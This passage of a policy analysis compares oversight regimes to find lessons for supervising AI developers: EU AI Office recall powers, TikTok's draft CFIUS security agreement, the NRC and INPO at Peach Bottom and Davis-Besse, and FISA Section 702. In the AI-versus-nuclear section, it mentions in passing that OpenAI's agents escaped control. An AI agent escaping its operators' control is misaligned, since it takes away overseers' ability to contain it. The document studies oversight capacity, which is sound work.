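Stan reported in late July that the unit holding the new powers had 36 people. The unit has more than 30 companies to question, which leaves about one person per company, even without the work of testing models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the policy organisation Pour Demain for at least 160 staff by 2030. July's amendments require "adequate resources" for the AI Office but leave the amount to the normal budget process. Outside experts could help with evaluations, but the shortage of independent testers would limit this too.

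The Commission also has to consider how the US government will react. After the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over advertising technology in September 2025, President Trump threatened a trade investigation. The Commission fined Musk's company X €120 million that December, and the US government then barred former European commissioner Thierry Breton from entering the country. The Commission still opened an investigation into X's AI tool Grok under the Digital Services Act in January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

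Recalling a model would test the Commission more than fining a company. Google and X could keep operating while they disputed their fines, but withdrawing a leading American model would immediately disrupt European companies that had built products on it. The Commission would face complaints from European businesses as well as from Washington. Its record on fines is encouraging but doesn't show how it would act under that much pressure.

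### Reviews without an end date

*Article 112* requires the Commission to report to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that. The reports cover the supervision system and the AI Office's performance, according to the summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 112* page.

A review is weaker than expiry because the AI Office keeps its powers whether the report is critical, late or never written. The Commission also reviews the work of its own department, and normally only the Commission can propose the legislation needed to change the Office's powers. Under an expiry clause, Parliament and the Council would have to vote to renew those powers.

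The Act's rules on delegated powers come closer to an expiry clause. These powers let the Commission adjust technical details, such as the threshold for systemic risk. They last five years but renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Lawmakers therefore have a chance to block renewal but do not have to decide whether the powers should continue.

Permanent powers may be better for audits, because an expiry date would encourage companies to delay cooperation and lobby against renewal. This argument is much weaker for an emergency ban on a single model, since a time limit on the ban would not put the whole system at risk.

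### What an unused power can prove

The public record is consistent with at least three explanations for an unused recall power. Companies may be behaving well because they fear it, no model may yet have warranted a recall, or officials may be unwilling to use it.

Four months is also too short to tell whether the AI Office is unwilling to evaluate models. If a willing office carried out one evaluation a year on average, at random times, it would still have a 72% chance of carrying out none in its first four months. An unwilling office would certainly carry out none, so the lack of evaluations is only about 1.4 times as probable if the office is unwilling. After three years without one, the ratio would be about 20, and unwillingness would be a much more plausible explanation.

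The AI Office's powers could be working even if it goes a long time without issuing a formal order, because a company might fix a fault during a dialogue to avoid one. The Office could provide evidence of this by publishing, after a delay, how many dialogues led a company to change or postpone a model, and how long each change took. It could also rehearse an evaluation by asking a provider for access to a model's weights and timing the response. This would show whether its testers could start work within days or would have to wait months for the company's lawyers and engineers.

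## TikTok's draft security agreement

The European AI Office has strong audit powers but few people to use them. US officials faced a similar problem in 2022, when TikTok offered them a security agreement with outside inspectors, a board of directors the government could veto, and a right to shut the app down in the United States. Officials concluded that the agreement would not work, partly because they could not monitor the company well enough, and Congress then passed a law to force a sale. A machine-learning system selects what appears in TikTok's feed, so the inspectors would have faced some of the difficulties of auditing an AI model.

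### From a purchase to a 90-page draft

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign purchases of US businesses. It can let a risky purchase stand if the buyer signs a mitigation agreement, a contract that sets security conditions. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, does much of its business in China. It bought the video app Musical.ly in 2017 and relaunched TikTok in the United States the next year. Officials feared that China's government could use ByteDance to collect Americans' data or secretly influence what they watched.

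The D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024) recounts that in August 2020 CFIUS decided no safeguards would be enough and President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell. ByteDance sued, and in February 2021 the court paused the case so the two sides could negotiate. By TikTok's count, the talks included at least 14 meetings or calls and nine written presentations. Fortune (2024) reported that the negotiations produced a draft of about 90 pages. TikTok submitted its last version in August 2022.

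### Directors and inspectors

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024) reproduces that version. Under it, TikTok would move its US security work into a subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, with three directors who had never worked for ByteDance or had financial ties to it. The directors would have to put US national security, as the government defined it, ahead of the subsidiary's own interests. Ama Adams, a lawyer quoted by Ropes & Gray (2023), thought the inspection rights and outside monitor were fairly typical of such agreements, but she had never seen one go so far to create a structure with "allegiance to the United States".

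| Overseer | Task | Who chose | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security directors | run the subsidiary | the companies, subject to a government veto | the subsidiary |
| Oracle | inspect and compile the source code | named in the draft | ByteDance, which had to fix any shortfall |
| Source code inspector | check the code independently | the subsidiary and Oracle, subject to a government veto | the companies, through an escrow account |
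| Cybersecurity auditor | audit data storage, code review and Oracle's own work | the subsidiary, subject to a government veto | the subsidiary |

A separate monitor would also have attended board meetings without a vote. ByteDance would have funded nearly all of this, directly or through the subsidiary, much as AI companies pay their own auditors under the White House Accord. But the draft gave officials a say in who did the work, and the source code inspector would have reported straight to them. ByteDance also could not have weakened Oracle by underfunding it, because an unresolved funding shortage was a ground for shutting TikTok down.

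Oracle, the software company that hosts TikTok's US systems, had the largest job. ByteDance would keep writing the code, and Oracle would have 180 days from the subsidiary's launch to finish inspecting all of it for the first time. After that, Oracle would have to inspect every update to the app on users' phones before release. Changes to the platform behind the app could go live first and be inspected within 30 days, so a harmful change there could run for a month before anyone had to look at it.

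The draft treated the government's silence as consent. If the government did not object to a proposed director within 21 days of receiving the necessary information, the appointment could go ahead. This protected TikTok from an agency that never replied, but an overworked agency could approve people by default without checking them. Officials could delay the deadline by deciding that the information was incomplete.

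### Two ways to shut the app down

The draft contained two stop powers, one for Oracle and one for the government agencies that monitored the agreement.

| | Oracle's suspension | Temporary stop |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | ByteDance would not make a code change needed to comply | any of twelve listed events |
| Who had to act | Oracle | the companies, or Oracle on government orders if they failed to |
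| Time allowed | two to four days' notice | three days after the event |
| Who could prevent it | the government, or a majority of the security directors with written reasons | the government |
| Who could lift it | Oracle | the government, "in their sole discretion" |

Six of the twelve events depended on a report from Oracle, the subsidiary or an auditor, such as a report that TikTok had deployed uninspected code. Most of the others were failures to set up the arrangement properly, such as missing the deadline for creating the subsidiary. A stop power of this kind gives a company some protection against false stops, because officials need a specific breach, but it also depends on inspectors finding that breach.

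Secret manipulation of the feed, one of the government's two main fears, was not on the list. If inspectors found that the recommendation engine did not match its documentation, ByteDance had to correct it. If ByteDance didn't, officials could publish the finding. Oracle might also have used its own suspension power if ByteDance refused a necessary change. But inspectors could not base such a finding solely on what the engine showed people. An inspector who noticed that videos critical of China were disappearing would still have had to find the cause in the software.

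This rule had a rationale, since a machine-learning system can produce odd results without anyone tampering with it. But when engineers can't fully explain a system's behaviour from its code, those results may be the best evidence there is. An AI contract with the same rule would stop an auditor from relying on behavioural tests alone, which are the main way outsiders assess models today.

The draft's terms on appeal and expiry were much weaker than its audit rights. Officials would decide whether a breach had occurred and how large the fine should be. TikTok could sue in Washington, but it would waive its defences against enforcement. If officials shut it down wrongly, it would have no right to damages under the agreement. The security directors could overrule a suspension by Oracle, but not a stop by the government. Neither a temporary stop nor the agreement had an end date, and only the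 government could terminate the agreement. TikTok could ask to amend it if circumstances changed, for instance after a stock market listing.

### Why the government refused

One objection was the amount of code to review. According to government filings, there were about two billion lines, and Oracle had estimated that a review would take three years. To finish in 180 days, Oracle would have had to work six times as fast, at about 11 million lines a day, while ByteDance's engineers kept changing the code.

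TikTok answered that Oracle could speed up the work with standard industry methods. The two sides may have had different kinds of review in mind. Reading every line of code could take years, while an automated scan followed by close study of the riskiest parts could be much quicker but would miss more. After long technical discussions with Oracle, the government doubted that the industry methods would be enough, though it did not dispute that they existed.

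Officials also argued that even a perfect review of the code would not prevent China from exerting influence through the platform's ordinary commercial features. TikTok's staff can promote chosen videos, a practice known as "heating". The software for this could look the same to an inspector whether an employee was promoting a singer or propaganda, so detecting misuse would require examining employees' decisions as well as the code.

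The government also told the court that it lacked the visibility and resources to monitor compliance, and so could not reliably deter violations. It did not trust ByteDance to comply voluntarily. Under the draft agreement, some US data would still go to China and ByteDance would still develop the recommendation engine. Officials predicted that the subsidiary's staff would give in to Chinese demands. They also objected that the temporary stop did not let them shut down TikTok based on their own assessment of the danger.

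TikTok said no other CFIUS mitigation agreement had a remedy of the same magnitude as the shutdown right. It complained that officials had stopped negotiating seriously after receiving the August 2022 draft, and had demanded a sale in March 2023 without explaining what was wrong with the draft. TikTok's *Emergency Motion for Injunction* (2024) added that the government had said only what China "could" do through the app, not what it was doing.

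The government admitted that it had no specific intelligence that China had manipulated what Americans saw. But it said that ByteDance had censored content outside China at the Chinese government's request, and the judges found it striking that TikTok never squarely denied manipulating content on China's orders. The government also suggested that it might lack evidence of manipulation in the United States because it could not monitor TikTok properly. That may be true, but a company has no way to clear its name if its auditor is too weak to find violations, because a clean record then counts for little.

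On 6 December 2024 the D.C. Circuit upheld the law requiring a sale. It treated the dispute over Oracle's review as a matter of judgement rather than fact and deferred to the government on national security, so it did not decide whether Oracle could have carried out the review. Since the agreement never took effect, the case shows what officials believed about their capacity, but not whether the safeguards would have failed.

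Closer supervision would have had its own drawbacks. Reason's *U.S. Emulates Communist China in New TikTok Draft Agreement* objected to the government's proposed powers, including the power to block changes to TikTok's moderation policies. The judges were also concerned that involving officials in the daily running of a platform for speech would raise constitutional questions. One argument for a sale was that it would need less supervision.

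### The T-Mobile penalty

CFIUS has enforced other mitigation agreements, though slowly. T-Mobile, whose largest shareholder is German, signed one in 2018 to get approval for its merger with Sprint, another US phone company. According to CFIUS, T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data between August 2020 and June 2021 and reported some incidents late, which delayed the government's investigation. The committee sent a notice of penalty in 2023 and settled the case in 2024 for $60 million. Hunton reported that CFIUS made the penalty public on 14 August 2024, more than three years after the violations ended.

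T-Mobile blamed technical problems that arose while it was combining its systems with Sprint's. According to Sweeting, the company said the problems affected information from a small number of law enforcement requests, which went to the wrong agency but never left the law enforcement community. CFIUS nevertheless concluded that the violations had harmed national security. It has not published enough for outsiders to judge how serious the harm was.

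The fine was by far the committee's largest up to then, according to White & Case's *CFIUS Announces Enforcement Updates, Including Details on Large Penalty Assessments*. It was also less than 0.3% of the price of Sprint, which TechRadar's *T-Mobile fined $60 million over unauthorized data access* puts at $23 billion. The case shows that the government can punish a breach of such an agreement. It is poor evidence that breaches get corrected promptly, because the government relied on the company to report its own failures and the company reported them late.

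Two smaller cases from 2024 involved independent directors and a protected subsidiary, safeguards that TikTok's draft also relied on. In one, a company's majority shareholders removed all its independent directors, leaving the post of security director vacant, and the company paid $8.5 million. In the other, the parties to an acquisition failed to move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary, and agreed to pay $18 million and sell the foreign owner's stake. TikTok's draft, though, allowed a shutdown if the subsidiary was not set up on time.

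The committee's record also helps explain why officials doubted in 2022 that they could deter ByteDance. CFIUS lists only two penalties from before 2023, the larger for $1 million. It has since added staff and raised the maximum fines, so its threats are probably more credible now than when TikTok made its offer.

### The joint venture of 2026

The Supreme Court upheld the sale law in January 2025, but President Trump repeatedly postponed its enforcement while investors negotiated. In January 2026 a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over US data protection, content moderation and the security of the recommendation algorithm. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each own 15% of it. ByteDance kept 19.9% and licensed the algorithm to the venture, which said it would retrain the algorithm on US users' data. ByteDance also kept control of TikTok's US advertising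 and online shopping.

Oracle is again the inspector, responsible for checking that the venture meets its national security terms. The venture has promised transparency reports and security certificates from outside experts. The full terms do not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell how many engineers inspect the code, what Oracle must do if it finds a breach, or whether the government can still order a temporary stop.

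The new ownership addresses the government's distrust of ByteDance better than the 2022 draft did. It does little to make the inspection easier, because there is no less code to inspect. Oracle has a new reason to be lenient, because it now owns part of the business that a serious finding could close.

### When an audit right exceeds the auditor's capacity

Suppose that inspectors have time to study only a sixth of a program, chosen at random. They have an 84% chance of finding at least one example of a fault that a careless company has repeated in ten unrelated places, but only a 17% chance of finding a single harmful change that someone has hidden. An overstretched audit can therefore catch widespread carelessness, but it gives little protection against deliberate deception, which officials feared from ByteDance.

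Constant updates make this worse. If engineers make 1,000 changes a day and inspectors can check 800, the backlog grows by 200 a day. After four months, a new change would wait 30 days for inspection, which is the limit TikTok's draft sets for changes to the platform. The inspectors would then have to slow the company down, check less carefully or miss the deadline. Commercial pressure could push them to check less carefully, since outsiders are least likely to notice that.

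TikTok's draft handled review backlogs better than its critics might suggest. App updates would have needed Oracle's approval, so a backlog would have delayed releases instead of letting unchecked code through. ByteDance would also have had 15 days to fix any shortage of money or time that Oracle reported. But extra money could not have supplied trained engineers in two weeks, and the 15-day rule did not hold back changes to the platform.

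Better tools have probably eased the problem since 2022. A review that once needed three years might now take much less time if AI models such as Mythos 5 look for flaws. These tools would help less with the harder question of why an employee promoted one video and not another. An AI company's auditor would also need to be careful about relying on that company's own model for the review.

AI models are harder to audit than ordinary software, because an inspector can't read a model's weights as a programmer reads code. The European Commission can demand a developer's weights, but its AI Office would still need time, computing power and specialists to learn anything from them. Before relying on an audit right, a government could run a trial audit on one recent update or model with a known fault planted in it, to learn how long the audit takes and whether the inspectors find the fault. Such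 a trial might have settled part of the argument over Oracle's review during the more than two years US officials spent in talks with TikTok and Oracle.

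## Private inspection and public shutdown powers in US nuclear power

TikTok's draft, which never took effect, assigned inspection to private firms and gave the government a shutdown right. American nuclear power has used a similar division for more than forty years. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up and pays for, inspects plants and grades them confidentially. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, also inspects plants and can order them to shut down. In 1987 it closed Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania a week after receiving a tip. In 2001 it drafted an order to close Davis-Besse in Ohio but agreed to a delay.

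### Grades, peers and premiums

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. A presidential commission told the industry to police its own standards as well as obey strict federal ones, and that December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. It found that a team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were INPO's permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry, some for a single inspection at another company's plant. They spent two weeks on site and several more weeks on preparation and review.

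INPO grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president reveals all the grades to the utilities' chief executives at a private meeting, where anyone whose plant has a 4 must explain why. The executives have reason to care about one another's plants, because an accident at one could turn the public against them all. Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, is named for this shared risk.

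The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, charges less for plants with top INPO grades. It also expects owners to belong to INPO or arrange equivalent oversight, so utilities have little practical choice about joining. Utilities jointly fund INPO according to how many reactors they own, much like the pool suggested for AI auditors. But their executives sit on the board that approves INPO's budget, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of both INPO and the NRC, has asked whether this compromises INPO's impartiality.

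INPO does not publish its assessments. It meets with the NRC four times a year to discuss trends, and notifies the agency of serious problems at particular plants. The NRC can also review INPO's work, but GAO, the audit office of Congress, noted in 1991 that the agreements allowing this were not legally binding.

### Two years of warnings at Peach Bottom

INPO warned Philadelphia Electric, which ran Peach Bottom, more than two years before the NRC closed the plant. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described this history in a confidential letter to a Philadelphia Electric director in January 1988. Austin, a senior executive at the company, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

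In December 1984, INPO inspectors found that supervisors were unwilling to confront poor work, and that plant managers expected head office to undermine them if they enforced higher standards. INPO returned a year later, sooner than usual, called standards "unacceptably low" and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive, met him privately and sent a team to check on progress. In autumn 1986 the grade improved to 4.

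The NRC had reached similar conclusions. In June 1986 it criticised Peach Bottom's management as ineffective and defensive, and in November its chairman raised his concerns privately with the chief executive, but the plant kept running.

The decisive evidence came from six General Electric engineers, contractors whom Philadelphia Electric had placed on the shifts late in 1986 to make the operators more professional. The engineers complained to the company's management about what they saw, without result, and then went to the NRC. NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) records that the agency learned on 24 March that operators had been sleeping in the control room. On 31 March the agency gave the company 36 hours to shut down the one reactor still running.

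The oil spill commission, drawing on Rees, credits INPO's concerns with prompting this order, but according to records from the time, INPO played a smaller part. Pate attributed the order to reports of sleeping operators, and his detailed chronology lists no INPO finding about sleeping operators before the shutdown. INPO had correctly diagnosed weak supervision, but its inspectors apparently missed the worst result, the sleeping. People probably behave better during a scheduled inspection, and the contractors, unlike the inspectors, were there every shift.

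Peach Bottom stayed in service for almost 15 months after receiving a grade of 5, although the commission also writes that this grade triggers a shutdown. That may have become true later. The insurer had arranged in 1984 to get INPO's reports on the company's reactors, but Pate mentioned no action by it either. Peer pressure and the threat of higher premiums had not been enough to get the plant shut down.

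### What INPO added after the order

After the shutdown, the chief executive asked INPO to form a panel of advisers from the industry. In August 1987 the company sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting the advisers. Pate told a committee of the company's board that the plan might well win permission to restart, but that the improvements probably wouldn't last because head office had not changed. The NRC's commissioners were also unconvinced, and at a public meeting in September they rejected the company's claim that the trouble lay mainly at the plant.

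INPO inspected again that month and gave Peach Bottom another 5. When its team presented the findings, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him about these problems when the company had just reorganised.

INPO also had trouble getting evidence. In December it asked to read the company's interviews about conduct on the shifts, and the company refused. Pate telephoned the chief operating officer and argued that a safety organisation had an inherent right to the facts. After a long conversation he got access for one INPO manager, who found seven inches of documents and no written analysis. Witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. The company had told INPO about some of this, but had made it sound less widespread. INPO could inspect the plant every year, but it had no enforceable right to audit the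 most important documents.

In his January 1988 letter, Pate objected that the company had punished operators and plant managers but apparently nobody at head office. He asked the company to send copies of the letter to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's chairman. Several top executives lost their jobs that year. According to the oil spill commission, the industry learned from the episode that INPO had real influence.

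Pate also criticised the company for adding too many new reviewers, including quality inspectors on every shift and outside experts to advise the board. He thought some were necessary, but that together they would undermine the managers who were supposed to be responsible. He believed the company was adding them partly because it thought the NRC wanted them.

In August 1988 the NRC proposed a $1.25 million fine for the company, a record at the time, and penalties for individual operators. Like the June 2026 order against Anthropic, the shutdown order had no end date, but the NRC published its reasons and discussed the restart in open meetings. In April 1989 its commissioners voted to let the plant restart, after staff advised them that the company had dealt with the root causes. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported that the plant had to complete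 a technical checklist under inspectors' scrutiny before it could return to full power, which was expected to take several months.

Before the order, executives could ignore INPO's accurate warnings and keep selling electricity. After the plant closed, they needed approval to reopen it, and the same criticisms contributed to some of them losing their jobs. Pate may have overstated INPO's importance in suggesting that the NRC would have accepted the August plan, since the commissioners rejected its central claim within weeks. But his inspectors gave the board a detailed case against its own executives, which would have been harder to dismiss as a regulator's misunderstanding of the business.

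The wider evidence for INPO is encouraging but hard to interpret. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the decades after its founding. But federal rules, equipment and training also changed, and every utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison.

### The order that the NRC drafted for Davis-Besse

A reactor's vessel head is the thick steel lid above its core. Dozens of metal tubes, called nozzles, pass through it to hold the machinery that moves the control rods. In early 2001, operators of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some nozzles. If a crack went all the way around, the pressure inside could eject the nozzle, and the reactor would lose cooling water. In August the NRC asked the 12 plants at greatest risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December, or to show that they could safely wait.

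FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the reactor's refuelling shutdown on 30 March 2002. *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2002), by the NRC's Inspector General, reconstructs what followed. All six other plants with reactors of the same make had found cracks. As a rough guide, the chance that a seventh would have them too is (6 + 1)/(6 + 2), or 88%, by Laplace's rule of succession.

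On 16 November the director of the NRC's reactor office sent his superior a draft order to shut Davis-Besse by the end of the year. He wrote that it would be "unacceptable" to let the plant run longer without an inspection. The agency's lawyers had no objection, and the draft went to the commissioners on 21 November.

About six days later, on the director's instructions, a senior manager told FirstEnergy about the draft and asked what the company could offer to avoid the order. By that afternoon, FirstEnergy had offered to shut the reactor down on 16 February, run it slightly cooler until then, limit maintenance on safety systems and assign an extra operator to respond to an accident.

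Between 12 and 16 NRC staff met on 28 November to discuss the offer and voted twice. In the first vote, on whether to accept the offer or issue the order, three wanted the order. The second vote was only on whether a nozzle ejection or other serious event was likely before 16 February, and everyone agreed that it was not. The director accepted the offer the next day. The change of question mattered because the NRC can order a shutdown whenever it lacks reasonable assurance of safety, even if an accident is unlikely.

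FirstEnergy shut the plant on 16 February and found cracks in five of its 69 nozzles. During repairs in March, workers discovered that boric acid in leaking cooling water had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick was holding back the reactor's water. The lining had begun to bulge, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), which called the incident the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. The reactor did not restart until March 2004.

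### Money, proof and the regulator's reply

The Inspector General concluded that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. The staff had openly considered the cost of an early shutdown, in keeping with an agency goal of reducing unnecessary burdens on companies. The supply of inspection equipment was also a reason to wait. One engineer believed the country had only two sets, so a plant that stopped on 31 December might have sat idle until a set became free.

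The Inspector General also found that staff had informally begun to demand absolute proof of a safety problem before shutting a plant. Davis-Besse's licence allowed no leakage from the nozzles, and FirstEnergy itself estimated that between one and nine were leaking. But nobody could confirm a leak without an inspection, which required a shutdown. If the NRC needed proof before it could stop the plant, the company could prevent a forced shutdown by postponing the inspection.

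Some officials worried needlessly about defending an order in court. FirstEnergy's president told investigators that he would have closed the plant before the deadline if the NRC had telephoned and said it was necessary, and the director confirmed that he had known this.

The NRC's commissioners rejected four of the five findings and accepted one in part. Meserve (2003), the chairman, replied for all of them in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*. He argued that staff had considered costs only after agreeing unanimously that a short delay posed no significant safety concern. He added that the original request had always allowed companies to justify a later date, and that the cracks turned out to be within the range staff had predicted. He called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge the decision by the corrosion, which nobody involved had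 known about. He conceded that the staff should have documented their reasons sooner.

He was right about hindsight, since the corrosion alone doesn't prove that a decision about cracks was unreasonable. But his claim that safety came first is hard to verify, because the staff kept no minutes or attendance list for the November meeting, and the agency wrote down its rationale only a year later. GAO's consultants found that the NRC had underestimated the risk, and that even its flawed estimate exceeded the level the agency generally accepted. NRC (2004) objected that GAO's draft report was not balanced.

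The NRC was also partly responsible for not knowing about the corrosion. GAO found that NRC inspectors at the plant had seen acid deposits on the vessel head and clogging air monitors, but had not understood what they meant or fully passed the information on. While the corrosion was probably spreading, the NRC inspected the plant less because it rated FirstEnergy a good performer.

INPO's role before the discovery is harder to judge. Its assessments are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it had warned FirstEnergy as clearly as it had warned Philadelphia Electric. Ideastream Public Media (2002) reported that INPO's later report on the corrosion was also confidential and became public through a leak.

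### Why one plant closed within a week

The NRC had essentially the same legal power in both cases. It closed Peach Bottom because it no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). The Davis-Besse draft relied on the same standard.

| Step | Peach Bottom | Davis-Besse |
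|---|---|---|
| Detect | INPO and the NRC saw weak management; contractors saw sleeping operators | NRC staff correctly expected cracks; inspectors saw signs of corrosion but did not recognise them |
| Report | contractors went to the NRC after managers failed to act | the crack risk reached the commissioners; the signs of corrosion did not |
| Decide | order seven days after the tip | agreed delay 13 days after the draft order |
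| Act | 36 hours to shut down | shutdown 47 days after the original deadline |

The NRC had witnesses at Peach Bottom, but at Davis-Besse it had only a strong inference from other plants. An official who orders a shutdown based on a probability will look foolish if the inspection finds nothing, while agreeing to wait will usually look sensible because most delays end without an accident.

A date is also easier to bargain over than misconduct, because the two sides can settle on one between their proposals. The NRC could not have compromised that way over operators sleeping on the job. FirstEnergy wanted 89 extra days and got 47. The threat of an order brought the inspection forward by six weeks, but the agency settled for about half of what it had said safety required.

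Deregulation in the 1990s had also shifted more of the cost of a forced shutdown to shareholders, where utilities had previously been able to pass it on to customers. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, but they do show that the same agency can hold a stop power and not always be willing to use it. GAO recommended written guidance for shutdown decisions, and the NRC disagreed. Such guidance could have settled in advance whether a company may keep operating while it postpones a safety test.

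### How AI differs from nuclear power

A nuclear plant changes little in two years, so INPO could show Philadelphia Electric a table of faults that had recurred in four successive years. AI models change so quickly that a fault might disappear before anyone follows it up, or reappear in a form that inspectors do not recognise.

Reactors also come in a small number of known designs. After cracks were found at Oconee, the NRC could within months rank every similar plant by likely risk. Anthropic responded comparably by searching its records after OpenAI's agents escaped, but nobody could have calculated which company's models were most likely to misbehave. Inspectors misread the boric acid deposits at Davis-Besse even though engineers had known for years that the acid corrodes steel. AI evaluators have far less established science, so they should expect to miss more.

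Liability may be the largest difference between nuclear power and AI. Under the Price-Anderson Act, all reactor owners must help pay for an accident at any plant if the damage exceeds that plant's insurance. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear policy, argues that this made the utilities one another's insurers and led them to create INPO. AI companies have no such arrangement. A disaster at one company might bring tougher rules for all of them, but that company's customers might also move to competitors.

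Peer inspection would also be more awkward for AI companies than for nuclear utilities. The oil spill commission warned that drilling companies might fear revealing trade secrets to one another or facing antitrust claims. Both worries apply to AI, where an inspector on loan from a rival would see the technology the companies compete on. Utilities also need a federal licence to run a reactor, so an owner who defies INPO still has to satisfy the NRC. An American AI developer needs no comparable licence to train or release a model.

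New reactor companies are now testing how much INPO's model depends on the established industry. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, Camacho (2026) reported that only one of the nine companies in an Energy Department pilot programme had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit fully to a framework built around larger plants. Meanwhile, the NRC was planning fewer inspections, partly because its chairman considered the industry's safety culture so strong. But the utilities built that culture after an accident that threatened them all, and many of the new companies have never built a reactor.

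## Secret surveillance orders and laws that expire

Foreign-intelligence surveillance in the United States is far more secretive than nuclear oversight, where INPO hides its grades from the public but shows each utility its own report, and the NRC gives public reasons when it shuts a plant. For almost 20 years, US officials have been able to order email, phone and cloud companies to hand over foreigners' messages without telling their customers. A company can contest such an order only in a court that sits mostly in secret. Congress has set a new expiry date each time it has renewed the power, so this surveillance law provides the longest record of how appeals and expiry dates work under secrecy.

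### How Section 702 works

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 normally requires a judge to approve each target, on evidence that the target is probably a foreign power or its agent. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, removes that requirement for foreigners outside the United States. According to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, agencies had about 350,000 Section 702 targets in 2025 and about 600 under the provisions that require individual orders.

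Under Section 702, the court approves rules instead of targets:

1. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify what kinds of intelligence they want. They attach procedures for choosing targets, protecting Americans' information and searching the data.
2. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, made up of 11 federal judges chosen by the chief justice, approves the package for up to a year or demands changes.
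3. Officials send directives to providers, who must then help collect the messages of particular phone numbers and email addresses.
4. A provider that objects can ask the court to set a directive aside. The government can ask the court to enforce it, and the court can hold a provider that still refuses in contempt. Either side can appeal to a three-judge court of review, and from there to the Supreme Court.

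The court sometimes refuses. In February 2025 it rejected a new certification on drug trafficking because the agencies' procedures omitted a stricter standard for information about Americans, then approved a corrected version seven weeks later. But the judges depend heavily on the Justice Department to tell them about violations, and agencies don't always change their behaviour after a ruling. In 2018 the court held that the FBI's searches of the data violated both the statute and the Constitution, yet Justice Department reviewers were still finding serious violations in 2021.

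Providers have little reason to challenge the directives in court. The government pays them for their help, the law protects them from customers' lawsuits, and they can be fined for refusing. Customers have more reason to object, but they don't know about the directives. The right to appeal therefore protects customers only if a provider is willing to pay for a case on their behalf, which they may never learn about.

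### Yahoo's defeat in 2008

In November 2007, Yahoo refused directives issued under the Protect America Act, a temporary law that preceded Section 702, and the government asked the surveillance court to compel it to comply. Yahoo argued that taking its customers' messages without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. The judges allowed it to make this argument on the customers' behalf, but the government showed some of its evidence only to the court.

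The court ordered Yahoo to comply in April 2008 and refused to suspend the order during an appeal. The government then proposed a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week, which would have totaled about $26 million after four weeks. Yahoo began handing over data in May. In August the court of review ruled against Yahoo, holding that this kind of surveillance needed no warrant and that the government's safeguards made it reasonable.

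The court published a redacted opinion in January 2009 that omitted Yahoo's name. The company's role became public in 2013. Other companies that had received directives could not file in support of Yahoo because they did not know about the case. By contrast, when Anthropic fought its Pentagon designation in open court, a trade association could file in its support.

The Protect America Act lapsed in February 2008, while the court was still considering Yahoo's challenge. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the court decided it could still enforce directives issued before the lapse, because Congress had written that they would stay in force until they expired. The case therefore left a precedent for continuing surveillance after the law authorizing it has ended.

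### The provider that won

In 2022 another company, still officially unnamed, persuaded the surveillance court that Section 702 did not cover it. It argued that, for the service in question, it was not an "electronic communication service provider" as the law then defined the term. The government appealed, and the court of review sided with the company in 2023. The judges added that Congress could close any unintended gap left by their reading.

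Congress widened the definition in April 2024, in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. It now includes any service provider with access to equipment that people use, or may use, to send or store communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels, homes and restaurants. Liza Goitein of the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for limits on surveillance, told Congress that the change covers a "dizzying range" of American organisations (Goitein, 2026). She was arguing for tighter limits before the next renewal. The Justice Department had promised to use the wider definition only for the type of company in the court case. That type is officially secret, so the public can't check whether the department has kept its promise.

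The two companies needed different evidence. Yahoo disputed whether its customers had enough protection, which depended partly on government procedures it could not fully examine. The second company's case depended on how its own service worked, which it knew better than the government did. This difference may explain the results, but so may the strength of the legal arguments, and two cases are too few to separate these explanations. Still, a secret appeal seems most promising when the appellant already has the important facts. An AI developer disputing how it scored against a secret threshold would be in a position more like Yahoo's.

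The 2023 victory also shows that such an appeal can correct a false claim of authority even when it is heard in secret. The ruling protected the company for about a year, until Congress changed the law. Congress may properly respond to a ruling about a statute by amending it, but most of the public had to follow the debate without knowing what kind of company Congress wanted the law to cover.

### Counting the FBI's searches

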